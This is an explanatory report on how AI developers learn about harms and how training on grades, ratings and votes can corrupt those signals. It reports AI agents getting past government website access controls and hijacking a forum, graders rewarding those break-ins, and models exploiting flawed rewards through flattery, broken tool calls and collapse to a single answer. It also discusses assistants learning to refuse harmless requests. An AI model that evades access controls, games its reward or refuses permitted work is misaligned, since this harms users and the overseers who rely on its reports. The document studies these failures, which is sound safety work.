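The longest gap came before OpenAI knew about the breach. No user had complained, and the agency hadn't noticed an intruder. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

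OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. At the end of September it apologised for its response. By then it had also linked its models' activity to systems at three other Australian public bodies, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

In its 20 July account of the long-running model, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. The Medicare breach a month earlier doesn't contradict this, because it happened in training and evaluation, not in the monitored deployment that OpenAI was describing. But the absence of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected them.

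Late discovery can also mean that training has already reinforced the wrong behavior. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. If those grades served as rewards, training made the agent more likely to repeat some of the break-ins. OpenAI says it has since improved this grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic.

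The case was one of 19 that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

### Who must report, and by when

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) summarises its deadlines. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a voluntary policy that OpenAI adopted in September 2026.

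| | Who reports to whom | Usual deadline | Other deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 15 days after becoming aware | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
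| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI to the public | 6 business days for a case that is ready to disclose | 12 business days for a case that needs a minor investigation; longer for complex cases involving third parties |

Both legal deadlines run from the day a company learns of an incident, however long ago it happened. If a 15-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email but 69 days after the breach. Such rules also give companies little reason to look for incidents, because a company that monitors less will learn of them later and have fewer to report.

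SB 53 targets very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and deception by a model that defeats the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The woman's bleeding wouldn't qualify, and the Medicare breach probably wouldn't either.

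According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also report critical incidents through the same confidential portal that developers use. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries once a year. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but other developers will struggle to write a test from a summary that leaves out whose model failed.

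The date when Article 73 starts to apply is less clear. In September 2025, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice introducing draft guidance, gave the date as August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

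Those postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, which defines high-risk systems and sets most of their providers' duties. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it may already apply, since the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't yet apply, so it is hard to see who would have to report before December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, also listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties facing delay.

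Systems already on the market when the rules start get a further exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says systems from the first group fall under the new requirements only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards. A system that retrains every night would therefore keep its exemption only if its ordinary updates don't count as substantial modifications.

Article 73 makes some allowance for uncertain causes. A provider must report an incident once it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause, even without proof. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A company that updates its system nightly could comply by keeping an unaltered copy of the checkpoint and everything that ran with it.

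Serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident under the Act, so the rule covers smaller harms than California's does. But a general chat assistant that answers a question about painkillers isn't normally a high-risk system, so neither law is likely to bring the woman's case to a regulator.

### How many incidents go unreported

Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly based on news articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. Both depend heavily on what journalists find out, so neither could have found most of OpenAI's 19 cases through news reports before OpenAI disclosed them. But journalists sometimes find incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. In September 2026, for example, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026,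 *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI harms these databases contain. Medical researchers have studied under-reporting for much longer. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies, comparing the number of side effects found by systematic searches with the number that doctors and others had reported. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

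If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. At 82% it would represent fewer than six, and at 98% it would represent 50. A regulator who doesn't know the under-reporting rate for a drug can't calculate the number of injuries from the number of reports.

AI incidents are probably even less likely to be reported. A doctor usually knows what drugs a patient takes, has learned to expect side effects, and has a standard form for reporting them. The doctor treating the woman's bleeding would ask about ibuprofen but might not ask who recommended it. Press interest in AI could increase reporting, but mainly of dramatic cases.

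Drug regulators can learn something from incomplete reports by comparing proportions. The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect by the same share for other drugs. The invented company could compare versions of its assistant in the same way. If 12 of the 60 reports since an update concern medicines, compared with 30 of the 600 before it, the ratio is 20% / 5% = 4. The company can calculate this without knowing how many people asked about medicines or what share of all problems users report.

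The ratio is a reason to investigate rather than an estimate of risk, because it would also rise if users started asking about medicines more often, or if a news story about drug interactions prompted them to complain. It can't reveal a harm that nobody reports, such as the one to the former partner.

### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, knows how many miles its cars have driven, while chat companies lack a comparable count of exposures. Injury crashes are also much easier to recognise than harmful advice. In an invented example, a driverless taxi company's cars have driven 270 million miles and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

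The 270 million miles driven are enough for a fairly precise comparison. If human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 in total, an 82% reduction leaves about 194. Chance would typically change that number by no more than 27 either way, which puts the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%. The choice of comparison matters more than chance, because human drivers cover different roads at different times than the system does and don't report every minor crash.

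The average is much less informative about a single software version. On the same assumptions, the driverless cars have 0.72 injury crashes per million miles. A new version that doubled the rate would have about seven injury crashes in its first five million miles, compared with the usual three or four. But an unchanged version would have seven or more by chance about 7% of the time. Even with every mile counted, it could take many millions of miles to be confident that an update had made the cars more dangerous.

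A good overall safety record can also hide problems on one kind of road. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo says that nobody was injured and no cars collided. After the order, it paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, two of which are in California (areas listed in Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

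The department relied on near misses instead of waiting for an injury. Near misses happen more often than injuries and come to light sooner. These also showed that an earlier repair hadn't worked. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News, but cars were still driving into construction zones six months later.

In a chat product, the nearest equivalent would be a dangerous answer that the user happened to ignore. A road crew can see a car in a closed lane, but a user who ignores bad advice about ibuprofen has no harm to report. The company would have to find that answer by grading or reading its conversations.

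## How learning from a signal damages the signal

A company that grades conversations will usually want to train on the grades, and that training changes the conversations the company grades next. A grader that worked well on last month's answers may therefore work badly on this month's, even if the grader hasn't changed. This is feedback-loop degradation, in which a signal becomes less valuable because the system that learns from it changes what the signal records.

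Learning from a signal can damage it when training steers a model toward a grader's mistakes, when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, when the company never sees the results of what it blocked, and when users change in response to the product.

### Training finds the grader's mistakes

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. The assistant writes several answers, and the company trains it towards the one with the highest score. That answer is probably better than average, but error probably raised its score too. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, error accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the mean score. With four candidates, the winner's score is on average 1.46 points above the mean, but its quality is only 0.73 points above, where a point is one standard deviation of quality.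 With 100 candidates, its score is 3.55 points above the mean and its quality is 1.77 points above.

Errors of this sort waste half the effort, but quality still rises. Quality can fall when errors are rare and large. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 falsely claims that a pharmacist has approved the advice, and that the judge gives every such answer full marks. The chance that at least one candidate makes this claim is about 0.4% with four candidates, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. The flaw would barely show up in a test of the judge on ordinary answers, but selecting from many candidates would often favor an answer with the false claim, and training would then make the claim common.

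*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reward errors are most serious among the highest-scoring outputs. Composer's broken tool calls and the flattery in the GPT-4o update show that models can learn to exploit a flawed reward in real products too.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far training can push an imperfect score before quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained other reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the new reward models, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning.

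The true score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. To describe the curve, the team measured how far a model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, averaged over the new model's answers. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the true score *R* follows

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

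reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh it. The true score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of its peak with best-of-*n* selection, and at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak with reinforcement learning. The team fitted the first formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

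Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their experiment didn't include errors in the labels, such as the thumbs-up for the answer about ibuprofen.

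The same curve appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods accurately. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

A newer result connects the safe distance to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality can't exceed

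σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the spread in answer quality, *K* is the limit on the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling but risks exploiting errors.

More data raises the limit on improvement very slowly. If *p* is 1 and each of the invented company's 10,000 daily ratings counts as a comparison, ten days of ratings allow only 11% more improvement than one day's. In experiments that treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log *M*. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

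Collecting fresh labels helps, up to a point. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β*d* log *k* to the true score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from four to eight. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that improvements began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. Meta's experience with ageing reward models suggests that a company may have to keep collecting labels anyway, to keep its reward model more accurate than chance.

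Language-model judges that apply written criteria have the same weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a judge's error into bias and random noise, and attributes reward hacking to the cumulative effect of optimising on the bias. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models trained on medical and scientific criteria learned to score well with the judge used in training, but a stronger judge didn't rate their answers higher.

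The proposed remedy was to remove a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the model never trained on one fixed list for long. This raised the scores the stronger judge gave by up to 3% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a research benchmark. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins. The two remedies can be used together, but neither helps with a mistake that the stronger judge also makes.

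### When a model's agreement with itself is the reward

Some developers train models on problems without an answer key. In majority-vote training, the model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Attempts that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The method relies on the most common answer being more likely to be right than a single attempt, which is true for many problems.

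This training makes the model more likely to give whichever answer it already gives most often. Suppose the assistant tells 60% of people on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine and tells the other 40% to avoid it. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the dangerous advice rises from 60% to 75%, then 86%, 92% and 96%. If the assistant had instead started by giving the safe answer 60% of the time, the same training would have raised that answer to 96%.

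*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely. *Co-RL* (2026) shows that with two possible answers, an even split is unstable, so a slight lead for either tends to grow.

### Early gains, then collapse

The method can work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using the majority answer from 32 attempts at each problem. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with an answer key. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with the answer key kept improving.

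As accuracy collapsed, the self-assigned reward jumped, because the model's attempts now agreed with each other almost perfectly. The model was producing nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question maximizes this reward. They recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks, which a developer can detect by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers.

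Better settings delay the collapse but don't seem to prevent it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tuned five self-reward methods and found that nearly all settings eventually failed, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. Methods that rewarded the model's confidence failed in other ways. One made answers too short, because the model has fewer words to be unsure about in a short text, and two made the model repeat itself, because repeated words are easy to predict.

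*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and so wins every majority vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from training a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions, using majority vote as the reward. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem and received the full reward of 1.0 because all its attempts agreed.

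The paper includes two examples, one about a sugar solution and one about a moment of inertia. In both, the correct answer appears in the model's working, but its final answer is 0. The model could apparently still solve the problems, but the reward depended only on agreement among answers. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those with extra training in mathematics improved under majority voting.

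### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang offer an explanation for why majority voting works even though the votes are often wrong. Each training update combines signals from hundreds of problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. The sum of 100 equal-sized errors in unrelated directions is only about ten times as large as one error, while the sum of 100 correct signals that share a direction can be 100 times as large as one signal.

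To test this, the team compared the update from each kind of label with the update from true labels. In the table, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means training moves the model away from the right answers. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Labels | Share that are wrong | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---:|---:|
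| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random flips did not harm the direction of the expected update, even at a rate of about 30%, though they made the update smaller. The length rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so its errors all favoured short answers and added up. An ordinary reward model scored 0.982, measurably below 1, because it favoured certain kinds of answers on every problem.

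Training on majority votes can correct the model even on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard test problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps. True labels still produced a better model. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the share with a correct majority rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. The voting errors also accumulated from step to step slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but the runs were too short to show the long-term effect.

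### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how such errors could take over. It starts from an odd result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, where majority-vote training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

In Ding's account, training does two things at once. It makes the model more certain of its answer to each problem, and it strengthens tendencies that affect all the answers, such as a preference for 0. With *N* problems, each one gets only 1/*N* of the training, while a shared tendency draws on all of it. Adding problems therefore slows the first process without slowing the second, and a small accidental preference has longer to grow before the individual answers settle. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

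*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)])

problems. Here δ is the size of the accidental preference, and λ is how strongly a shared tendency moves each answer. *F*(*a*) is the average push towards the majority answer at the model's starting confidence *a*, and *F*\* is the largest that push can be. With two possible answers and three attempts per problem, the push is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability of the favoured answer.

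In one simulation, the threshold was about 536 problems. Doubling λ would cut it to roughly a quarter of that. If the model starts out more than 79% sure of every answer, the simple theory predicts no collapse, because a small shared push isn't enough to change the answers.

Ding then trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. Redesigning the network to remove the shared tendency prevented collapse in every run, and restoring the tendency brought collapse back. The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. It predicted almost no risk for one version of the network, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Rewarding the network for keeping its two answers balanced stopped it from always giving the same one, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

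The two October papers are compatible. Wilson and colleagues looked at individual updates and short runs, in which the errors nearly cancelled. Ding describes what could happen to the small remaining error if training continues. Neither paper followed a large language model from useful early training to collapse, so the connection between their findings is plausible but unproven.

### What carries over to safety grading

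All of these experiments used reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and science, where each problem has one short correct answer. None trained a model on safety verdicts, so the specific limits, such as 512 problems or 1,000 steps, shouldn't be applied to a safety judge. But whether a grader's errors are in the same direction matters for a safety judge too.

Safety judges' errors often follow a pattern. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, favours answers that begin with an apology, which can be added to an answer on any subject. A judge that misjudged a random 20% of answers might still push the assistant in the right direction, but a more accurate judge whose mistakes all favoured apologies could teach it to apologise before giving harmful advice. A company should therefore check what its judge's mistakes have in common, as well as how many there are.

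Random errors also do more damage when what the company wants to detect is rare. A batch of 256 randomly chosen conversations from the invented company has a 2.5% chance of containing a harmful one. Even if the judge's false flags cancelled out, most batches would contain no information about harm.

If an assistant judged its own safety by how well its answers agreed with each other, it could learn to refuse every request, much as 0 became the answer to everything in the science experiment. Its refusals would agree perfectly and would seldom break a safety rule. The company could detect this by tracking how often the assistant refuses harmless requests.

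An outside check is a better protection where one exists. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the model's majority answer to a mathematics problem and rewards it only if a proof checker confirms it. When the checker couldn't confirm an answer, rewarding the majority answer anyway gave worse results than giving no reward. A company could similarly check medical answers against a drug-interaction database and withhold the reward when the database has no entry. But it couldn't use any comparable database to check whether the man's former partner wants him to find her.

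### Refused requests leave no outcome

When an assistant refuses a request, nobody learns what would have happened if it had answered. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Bail decisions have the same problem, because a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned.

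Suppose the invented company receives 1,000 requests a day for help in finding a person. Its filter blocks 800 of them, and two of the 200 that it allows lead to harm. If *h* is the share of blocked requests that would have led to harm, the overall share is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × *h*.

The company has no outcomes to estimate *h* from. Going by outcomes alone, the true share could be anywhere from 0.2%, if every blocked request was innocent, to 80.2%, if all of them were dangerous.

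Retraining on this record can make some mistakes permanent. If the filter wrongly allows a dangerous kind of request, harm may eventually reveal the error. But the company never collects examples of nurses safely using answers about toxic doses if the filter blocks their questions, so the next version is likely to block them too. User complaints can correct some of these mistakes, but many nurses will just look up the answer elsewhere.

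A related problem arises when a company uses past discoveries to choose where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) studies software that sends police to the areas where it predicts the most crime. Officers can record only the crimes they find where they are sent, and the software then learns from those records. The paper models this as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which neighbourhood the police patrol. The ball goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the police find a crime.

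If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, its share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. If the two have equal crime, the split depends on the starting record and on luck, and more data doesn't correct it.

A safety team could create the same loop by assigning reviewers to subjects in proportion to the number of harmful answers it has already found in each. Suppose medical answers are harmful twice as often as privacy answers, and the team starts with ten known cases of each. On average, the medical total grows in proportion to the square of the privacy total.

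| Known privacy cases | Known medical cases | Share of reviews given to medicine |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 30 | 90 | 75% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

Allocating reviews in proportion to actual risk would give medicine 67% of them. Above that share, the record increasingly reflects where reviewers have been looking. An increase in privacy harms, such as more people tracking down former partners, could go unnoticed because hardly anyone is reading those conversations.

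Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by giving less weight to crimes discovered in places the police visit often, so that the long-run split of patrols matches the neighbourhoods' actual shares of crime. Reports from residents also reduce the problem, but don't remove it if the software keeps learning from what patrols find. A safety team can make the equivalent correction by weighting each harmful answer by the inverse of its chance of being reviewed, as in the sampling methods for flagged and unflagged conversations.

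Blocked requests need a different remedy, because weighting can't recover an outcome that had no chance of occurring. The company can have people read a random sample of blocked requests, or have the assistant write answers that are graded but never sent. Either method can reveal that the filter is too strict, but not what the user would have done with the answer. Answering a few blocked requests at random would show that. This might be acceptable for mild requests, but not for one from a man who says his former partner moved to get away from him.

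### Users adapt or leave

Users also respond to the product. After a refusal, the man could ask again and describe his former partner as an old school friend. If many users learn to do this, the filter will flag fewer requests even though the harm hasn't fallen. Users who dislike an update may cancel their subscriptions, which can raise the average rating without making anyone happier.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use that term for predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss on a piece of data *z*, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

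PR(θ) = E\_{*z* ∼ *D*(θ)} ℓ(*z*; θ).

The best settings are those with the lowest performative risk. Settings are stable if retraining on the data they produce would produce the same settings again. Repeated retraining can settle only on stable settings, because each round treats the current data as fixed and ignores how the new settings will change that data.

The difference matters when users can leave. Suppose the invented company can set its assistant's caution, θ, anywhere from 0 to 1. Careful users want 1 and impatient users want 0, and each user's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between θ and what they want. Careful users leave as the assistant becomes less cautious, and their share of all users is 0.2 + 0.4θ.

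For any fixed group of users, the level of caution that minimizes average dissatisfaction equals the share of careful users. If the company starts with caution at 0.90, careful users make up 56% of its customers, so it retrains to 0.56. Some careful users then leave, and the next three rounds of retraining lower caution to 0.42, 0.37 and 0.35. Caution settles at 0.33, where retraining no longer changes it and average dissatisfaction is 0.222.

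Dissatisfaction is lowest, at 0.200, when caution is 0. At that setting, most careful users have left, and the impatient majority is fully satisfied. A company that predicted how users would react and minimized dissatisfaction would therefore choose no caution. The measure covers only current users' satisfaction, so it excludes harm to those users, to users who have left, and to people who never used the product.

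Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining will settle. The data must not react too strongly to the model. They call *D* ε-sensitive if changing the settings by some distance changes the data by at most ε times that distance, as measured by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least an amount γ in every direction, and smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. Retraining then converges to a single stable point whenever

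ε < γ/β.

In the example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so the condition holds, and each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to the stable point. If users reacted more strongly than one for one, each round could move the system further away. The losses used to train language models aren't strongly convex, so a company can't rely on this guarantee. But it still has reason to watch how much the user population changes after each update, because a strong reaction makes it less likely that retraining will settle.

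### Outcomes that arrive 144 versions late

Cursor can release a checkpoint every five hours. If a company keeps up that pace and an injury comes to light 30 days after the conversation, the company will have trained 144 more versions without knowing about the injury.

That is enough time to pass the peak of the overoptimisation curve. Suppose the reward stays the same, each release moves the model an equal distance from its starting point, and true safety peaks at release 50. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, safety would return to its original level by about release 136. The assistant would already be less safe than when training began by the time the first 30-day outcomes arrived. Those outcomes would come from the earliest release, so they would not show the decline.

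The company would also have to reweight the late outcome before training on it, as with other old data. After 144 releases, the outcome would get about a quarter of its original weight if each release made the original answer 1% less likely, or about 4.2 times its original weight if each made the answer 1% more likely.

Strong corrections based on old information can make matters worse. Suppose the company tries to keep caution at a target level, and after each release it corrects a fraction *k* of the latest error it has measured. If the measurement is *m* releases old, the error *e* follows

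*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* · *e*(*t* − *m*).

When each release corrects a fraction *k* of the error measured *m* releases earlier, the error shrinks to zero only if *k* is positive and less than 2 sin(π/(4*m* + 2)). With a delay of 144 releases, the limit is about 0.011, so each release can safely correct only about 1% of the measured error. Above the limit, the company keeps correcting a problem it has already fixed, and the assistant swings further each time between too much caution and too little.

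With one release a month, the same 30-day delay would equal one release, and the limit on *k* would be 1. But users' ratings and edits would then be up to a month old when the company trained on them.

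## What each signal can be used for

A signal that would mislead an assistant if used to train it can still help a reviewer decide which conversations to read first. A signal has to be more accurate the harder the company pushes the assistant towards outputs that score well on it, whether or not they are good.

Using a signal to point reviewers to cases puts the least pressure on it. OpenAI uses worsening mood this way. If the signal is wrong, a reviewer loses a few minutes and the assistant doesn't change. Using a signal to raise an alarm puts a little more pressure on it, because staff may withdraw an update in response.

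When a company builds tests from a signal, someone can confirm each case first, which removes many errors. But developers will then adjust later versions until they pass, so a badly chosen test can do damage for a long time. Using the signal to block releases adds selection pressure, because the signal then decides between finished versions. A company that tries many candidates will tend to pick one that passed by luck or that happens to exploit a flaw in the release check.

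A signal can be used to rank training data, which determines the answers the next version of the model imitates. Meta uses thumbs-up predictions this way without rewarding them directly. Ranking can put almost as much optimization pressure on the signal as a reward would, since imitating only the top-scoring answers is a form of reinforcement learning. The pressure is lower if the signal is one of several criteria. Using the signal as a direct reward puts the most pressure on it, because every update then reinforces anything that raises the score, on every subject.

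A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a gate that passes or blocks one release a night supplies at most 365 bits a year. The invented company's 10,000 daily thumbs ratings, used as rewards, could supply that many in under an hour. This comparison is rough, because developers who study the detailed test results and retrain until the model passes optimize against the gate far more than the bit count suggests.

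### The sources compared

Where a source supports different uses for satisfaction and safety, the table gives both.

| Source | Coverage | Delay | Main bias | Ease of manipulation | Strongest use the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and reactions | Low, because few users bother | Minutes, because users react as they read | Towards flattery and goodbyes, because users rate how an answer feels | Easy, because a few hundred accounts can outweigh the rest | Satisfaction: ranking training data, because direct reward encouraged flattery. Safety: pointing reviewers to harm that users notice |
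| Work that users keep or delete | High in coding tools, because users do something with almost every edit | Minutes to months, because some faults surface late | Towards work that looks right, because users test what they can see | Moderate, because heavy users supply most of the data | Satisfaction: direct reward, because it records real use and Cursor caught two loopholes. Safety: none alone, because insecure code survives too |
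| Follow-up messages and mood | High, because many users reply | Minutes to hours, because users reply when they see a problem | Against harm that pleases the user, because it causes no complaint | Moderate, because anyone can fake anger but a judge can read the context | Pointing reviewers to cases, because rule-breaking was twice as common where mood worsened |
| Complaints and reports | Very low, because people must notice harm and fill in a form | Hours to months, because some harm appears late | Towards harm that users recognise and mind | Easy to submit, harder to get past staff who check | Building tests, because a confirmed report can contain the details needed to repeat the failure |
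| Language-model judges | Nearly complete, because verdicts are cheap | Minutes, because nobody has to read anything | Towards the assistant's own mistakes, because both may share gaps in knowledge | Easy for training to exploit, because errors follow patterns | Direct reward for limited training, because no other safety source supplies enough verdicts |
| Human review of a random sample | Tiny but fair, because every readable conversation can be drawn | Days to weeks, because reading is slow | Towards harm that a generalist can recognise | Hard for users, because they can't choose the sample | Blocking a release over common faults, because the estimate doesn't depend on who complains |
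| Confirmed incidents | Almost none, because most harm goes unreported | Weeks to months, because someone has to trace the cause | Towards harm that people can connect to the assistant | Hard to fake, easy for a company to leave undiscovered | Building tests, because the harm is certain but the cases are too few for a reward |

No signal from users supports a safety use stronger than building tests, and even that depends on staff who confirm the report.

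The entry for judges is the most open to dispute. Their errors follow patterns, which is a good reason to use them only as a gate. But if a company rewards satisfaction and not safety, no other reward counters the satisfaction reward. In experiments on overoptimisation, true quality rose before it fell, so a limited amount of training against an imperfect judge can help. A different judge and human reviewers should check the result.

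### Evidence kept out of training

A random audit is most useful if the company never trains on it. If the company uses reviewers' verdicts as rewards, the assistant can learn to produce answers that those reviewers mistake for safe, and the next audit will overstate how safe the assistant is.

Using an audit to choose between versions can also bias its result. Suppose 20 candidate versions all give faulty answers 1% of the time, and reviewers read 3,000 answers from each. They should find about 30 faults per version on average, but the lowest count will be only about 20, by chance. A company that releases the version with the lowest count and trusts that count will believe it has cut faults by a third. Reviewers can correct this by reading a new sample of answers from the chosen version.

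Staff will still want to fix what an audit finds, so they need separate cases for learning and checking. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for agents. The filter's developers split examples into a discovery pool and held-out pools before changing anything. They keep near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign in the same pool so that the filter can't pass a check by recognising a slightly reworded example. When production examples have no label, a stronger judge grades them without seeing the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the judge and filter disagree and a sample of those where they agree, because both can be wrong.

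If the company replaces the judge and the assistant in the same week, it can't tell which one caused a change in the score. Keeping the judge fixed avoids this problem, but a fixed judge still needs regular checks on current outputs.

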